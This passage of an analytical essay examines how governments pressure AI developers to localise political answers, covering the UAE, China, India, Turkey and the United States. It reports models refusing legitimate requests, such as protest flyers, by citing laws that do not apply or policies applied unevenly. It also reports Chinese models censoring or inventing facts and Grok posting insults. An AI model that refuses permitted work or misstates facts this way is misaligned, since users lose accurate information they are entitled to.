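That claim comes from one anonymous source and describes what a customer wanted. It doesn't show that OpenAI agreed. The global ChatGPT would stay available in the UAE, with notices where Emirati law restricts an answer. According to Albergotti, OpenAI adapts a model for a country through post-training, because retraining it from scratch would cost too much. So technical difficulty is unlikely to stop a government from getting a model that follows its political line.

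Article 94 of the UAE's constitution guarantees that judges are independent. In 2013 the country's highest court convicted 69 people of plotting against the government, in a mass trial that allowed no appeal. An assistant that cites Article 94 when asked about the UAE's courts is supplying local law. If it leaves out the trial, it is removing content, and if it concludes from Article 94 that the courts are independent, it is adopting the government's view of them. OpenAI's policy requires ChatGPT to disclose the omission and forbids it to adopt that view for the government's sake.

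The risk in a government's version of an assistant depends on who uses it. A press officer who asks for a draft statement wants the government's position and knows that is what she is getting. A citizen using a public-service app may mistake the same position for an impartial assessment. OpenAI's ban on manipulation might cover that app, but the company hasn't explained whether a flattering account of the courts would count as manipulation.

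OpenAI's business in the UAE has since grown. On 2 November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, attended the signing of four agreements in Abu Dhabi, including a five-year deal with G42's subsidiary Inception42 to spread OpenAI's models through government, business and education. *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (Gulf News, 2026) doesn't mention a localised ChatGPT or limits on content, but the report comes from the state news agency, which would have little reason to publicise any political line the models had to follow.

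One of these projects shows how localisation can supply local law. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how Abu Dhabi has put a set of its regulations into a form that AI systems can read, starting with food imports. The systems check permit applications, officials make the final decision, and each assessment can be traced to the rule behind it. Wrong assessments are therefore fairly easy to find, unlike errors in a claim such as "the courts are independent", which nobody can trace to a rule in the same way.

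OpenAI runs such partnerships through its OpenAI for Countries programme. Sherwood News compared the UAE talks with the programme's stated aim of building AI "rooted in democratic values". The programme also serves democracies. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI announced a partnership with Chile to train civil servants and help local start-ups, with support from a US Commerce Department export programme. A policy written for Estonia and Chile will face few difficult cases in those countries.

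### China's rules

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, set the terms for every service offered to the public in mainland China, so the government doesn't have to negotiate with each company. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, undermines national unity or harms "the nation's image". It also requires them to make their output more accurate and reliable. These demands conflict when an accurate statement is unflattering. For example, saying that Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party could harm the nation's image, even though Chinese leaders have said much the same.

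Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the regulator for services that could influence public opinion. By November 2025, 611 services had completed the filing, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia. In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document under which a model should refuse at least 95% of a bank of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a bank of acceptable ones. The acceptable questions must include some about China's political system and image. To comply, a company therefore needs a model that gives acceptable answers about the state, rather than one that refuses to discuss it.

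Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, measured what Chinese models leave out. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, based on events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages blocked in China. They asked four Chinese and five American models each question 100 times. Most of the models dated from 2023, but DeepSeek and GPT-4o dated from 2025.

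When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even when Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

Some of the answers were worse than refusals. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, meaning they lacked the key parts of the correct answer, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. Another answer, about the jailed dissident Wei Jingsheng, questioned whether he was a democracy activist and added that China is "a country ruled by law".

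A user who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere, but a student who has never heard of Liu has no reason to doubt the answer about the Japanese scientist.

Pan and Xu considered whether Chinese training text or weaker technology could explain the gap. The language of the question mattered much less than where the model came from. If the training text were the whole cause, asking in English should have removed most of the refusals. The gap was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which users of China's censored search engine can look up, but if weaker technology were the cause, Chinese models should have done poorly on those topics too.

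The pattern fits deliberate compliance, but the study can't prove it. ChatGLM refused least among the Chinese models. This may be because it came out before the Measures took effect, which would suggest that the rules matter, or because it came from a university group. Companies may also censor more than the rules demand. For example, DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, perhaps because inscriptions nearby praise Mao.

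### India, Turkey and the United States

Elected governments also pressure developers. In February 2024 an Indian user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that critics had accused him of policies "some experts have characterized as fascist", and mentioned the treatment of dissent and religious minorities. In screenshots, it gave much more cautious answers to the same question about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior technology minister, said that Gemini had broken India's internet rules and criminal law. Google said it had acted quickly to fix the problem and that Gemini could be unreliable on politics.

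On 1 March, weeks before a general election, the technology ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to prevent bias and threats to the electoral process, and to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors protested, and Chandrasekhar said the permission rule was meant for large platforms. In a new advisory on 15 March, the ministry dropped the rule but still told companies to label output that might be unreliable.

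Part of the complaint was reasonable. If the screenshots were representative, Gemini answered the question about one leader but avoided it about two others, which is unequal treatment unless it had a relevant reason. It also attributed the charge to "some experts" without identifying them or giving their definition of fascism. But Gemini could have fixed both faults by defining fascism and applying the definition to all three men. Google instead restricted questions about elections, in India and elsewhere, which treats politicians more equally but gives voters less information about all of them.

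In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replied to users on X with vulgar insults about Turkish President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother and Kemal Atatürk, the republic's founder. An Ankara court ordered a block on certain posts, about 50 according to the law professor Yaman Akdeniz, and prosecutors opened an investigation. Grok itself stayed available. It had also praised Hitler that week, and xAI deleted those posts without a Turkish court order.

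Turkish users lost little information when the insults disappeared. Turkey's law against insulting the president, which carries up to four years in prison, is a bigger concern. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a man convicted under it for Facebook posts, and objected to the special protection it gives a head of state. If a developer trains its assistant to avoid anything that might break this law, the assistant may also avoid saying that Erdoğan's government has put pressure on judges.

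The United States has used its power as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order doesn't regulate what companies offer the public. The White House budget office issued detailed guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Vendors have to give agencies documents about their models and a way for users to report bad answers.

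The order shares an idea with OpenAI's policy, since it lets developers build in ideological judgements that the user asks for or can readily see. But it also calls "diversity, equity and inclusion" a dogma that models must not favour, and lists "systemic racism" among the concepts it objects to. The US Sentencing Commission reported in 2023 that Black men received federal sentences 13.4% longer than white men's. A model sold to an agency can report that figure, because the order requires accuracy. Whether the figure shows systemic racism in American courts is disputed, and the American government has told its suppliers that it distrusts the answer "yes". Companies that sell similar models to agencies and the public may find it simplest to have them give everyone the cautious answer.

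### Restrictions that reach other countries

A government's rules may also affect users who live outside its borders. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Researchers used an internet connection in Australia and asked for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. *An Export We Don't Want*, by Board member Suzor, lists Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey as the restrictive places in the test, and Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States as the permissive ones.

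On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of requests about the permissive ones. Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer against Thailand's king and cited the Thai law against insulting him, though that law doesn't apply to a protester in Sydney.

The Oversight Board couldn't determine the cause. The caution may come from the models' training text, or the models may be responding as if the user were in Bangkok and at risk. When models advised against protesting restrictive governments, they often cited danger to the protester rather than any merit in the government. The Board used few prompts, and a request for a flyer is different from a question about courts. When the Board asked for opinions instead, models refused about equally often for both groups.

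Some models in the study refused to write a flyer, citing a policy against criticising named leaders, but wrote the same flyer about Trump or King Charles. A model's explanation of its own refusal is therefore poor evidence that a law required it. A company's notice that a law restricted an answer is reliable only if it comes from the part of the system that applies the restriction, and names the country and the rule. The Oversight Board wants companies to give users such notices, covering informal government pressure as well as laws, and to publish how they respond to government requests.

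### The argument from sovereignty

Defenders of localisation can make a strong argument from sovereignty. States regulate speech within their borders, and a foreign company that sells a product there has no more right to ignore the law than a local newspaper. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, while the United States protects it, and few people think an American chatbot should follow American law in Berlin. Societies weigh reputation, religious peace and free speech differently. If a company refuses to adapt, its own rules govern what people can read, and voters in Nairobi or Jakarta cannot remove its managers.

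Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, by researchers who worked on Freedom House's internet report, accepts part of this. Governments have good reasons to want AI that understands local culture, keeps sensitive state data under control and brings economic benefits outside the richest countries. But the researchers worry that a government will use culture to justify censorship. Thailand's science agency has built a model to understand "Thai context and culture", in a country where criticising the monarchy can lead to prison.

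The argument is weakest when the question is about the state itself. A court that punishes people for saying it obeys the government is ruling on its own conduct. If the government decides what an assistant may say about its courts, a favourable answer is no evidence that the courts are good, because the assistant would say the same about bad ones. This harms even honest courts, because nobody can distinguish the praise they deserve from compulsory praise.

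Someone who wants a country judged favourably can also supply a standard that flatters it, rather than censor criticism. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts in Russia that promoted a supposed research institute in Israel with a "sovereignty" index on which Russia did well. An assistant told to respect local standards could cite such an index and seem careful about its sources.

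Defenders of these limits can argue that voters may want them. An elected parliament might ban verbal attacks on judges because it thinks public contempt would weaken the courts, and the judges it protects may be excellent. This argument deserves weight where people can campaign against the ban. But if the ban stops people from learning that judges lost their posts, their support for it is poor evidence of what they would want if they knew.

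Two checks distinguish ordinary regulation of speech from a state's protection of itself. The first is whether the law allows true statements. A ban on Holocaust denial doesn't keep accurate information from users, while a ban on harming the nation's image can. The second is whether the law treats a sentence the same way when another country's name is swapped in. A law that forbids a sentence about the country's own courts but allows it about a neighbour's protects an institution rather than a general standard of speech. China's rule on the national image fails both checks. A general defamation law that accepts truth as a defence passes both, though courts can still enforce it unfairly.

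The UN's Human Rights Committee considers laws that punish criticism of the government incompatible with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, according to the Oversight Board. India, Turkey and the United States have joined the covenant. China has signed but not ratified it, and the UAE has done neither, so a developer that objects to Chinese or Emirati rules has to appeal to a standard that those governments haven't fully accepted.

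### The compliant rival

A developer that refuses a government's terms may leave users with something worse. From 2006 Google ran a censored search engine in China that told users when it had removed results. In 2010 it stopped censoring and moved the service to Hong Kong. That left Chinese users mostly with Baidu, which also censored results. Today a government can fund its own model or promote a local company's. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2026* (2026) reports that repressive governments have stepped up their efforts to cut people off from the global internet, which makes foreign products easier to replace.

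A localised assistant may also have more relevant information than a foreign one. Just Security's article cites a November 2025 experiment by the research lab Gazzetta, in which DeepSeek had more information than ChatGPT or Gemini about labour organising in China but suppressed more of it. A Chinese factory worker asking about organising might therefore get less help from DeepSeek than from the other two, even though it has more of the information she needs.

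This is a good argument for offering an assistant that omits some content and tells its users so. A user in Abu Dhabi who is told that part of an answer was left out for legal reasons knows more than one who gets a seemingly complete answer from a rival assistant. She can also still use the assistant for medicine, homework and contracts, which is most of what people want. But the argument doesn't justify changing the assistant's judgments. A foreign assistant that calls the courts independent because the government wants it to gives the same false assurance as the local one, and users may believe it more readily because it is foreign.

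Refusal also has benefits outside the country concerned, because a developer that has written one monarchy's political line into a model will struggle to tell the next government that it can't be done. If the developer refuses, people in the country may still have alternatives to an obedient local product. Albergotti points out that people can run open models on their own devices without the restrictions, and that dissidents could pass around versions that question their rulers. Doing so takes some skill and, in some countries, courage.

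If a law would force an assistant to praise a country's courts, the developer can have the assistant decline questions about them and name the law as the reason. If the government also forbids naming the law, the developer should stop offering assessments of that government's institutions in the country, and say so publicly elsewhere. It could still offer the rest of the product there, unless the government makes praise a condition of the licence.

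Outsiders can check whether a developer keeps to such limits. They could ask the localised and global versions the same 100 questions about a country's institutions, list the facts in each answer, and look for a notice wherever the localised answer omits a fact. This works for ChatGPT, which anyone can use, but not for a version that only officials can open. For those versions, OpenAI would have to publish the instructions and training goals it agreed with the government, or give independent researchers access.
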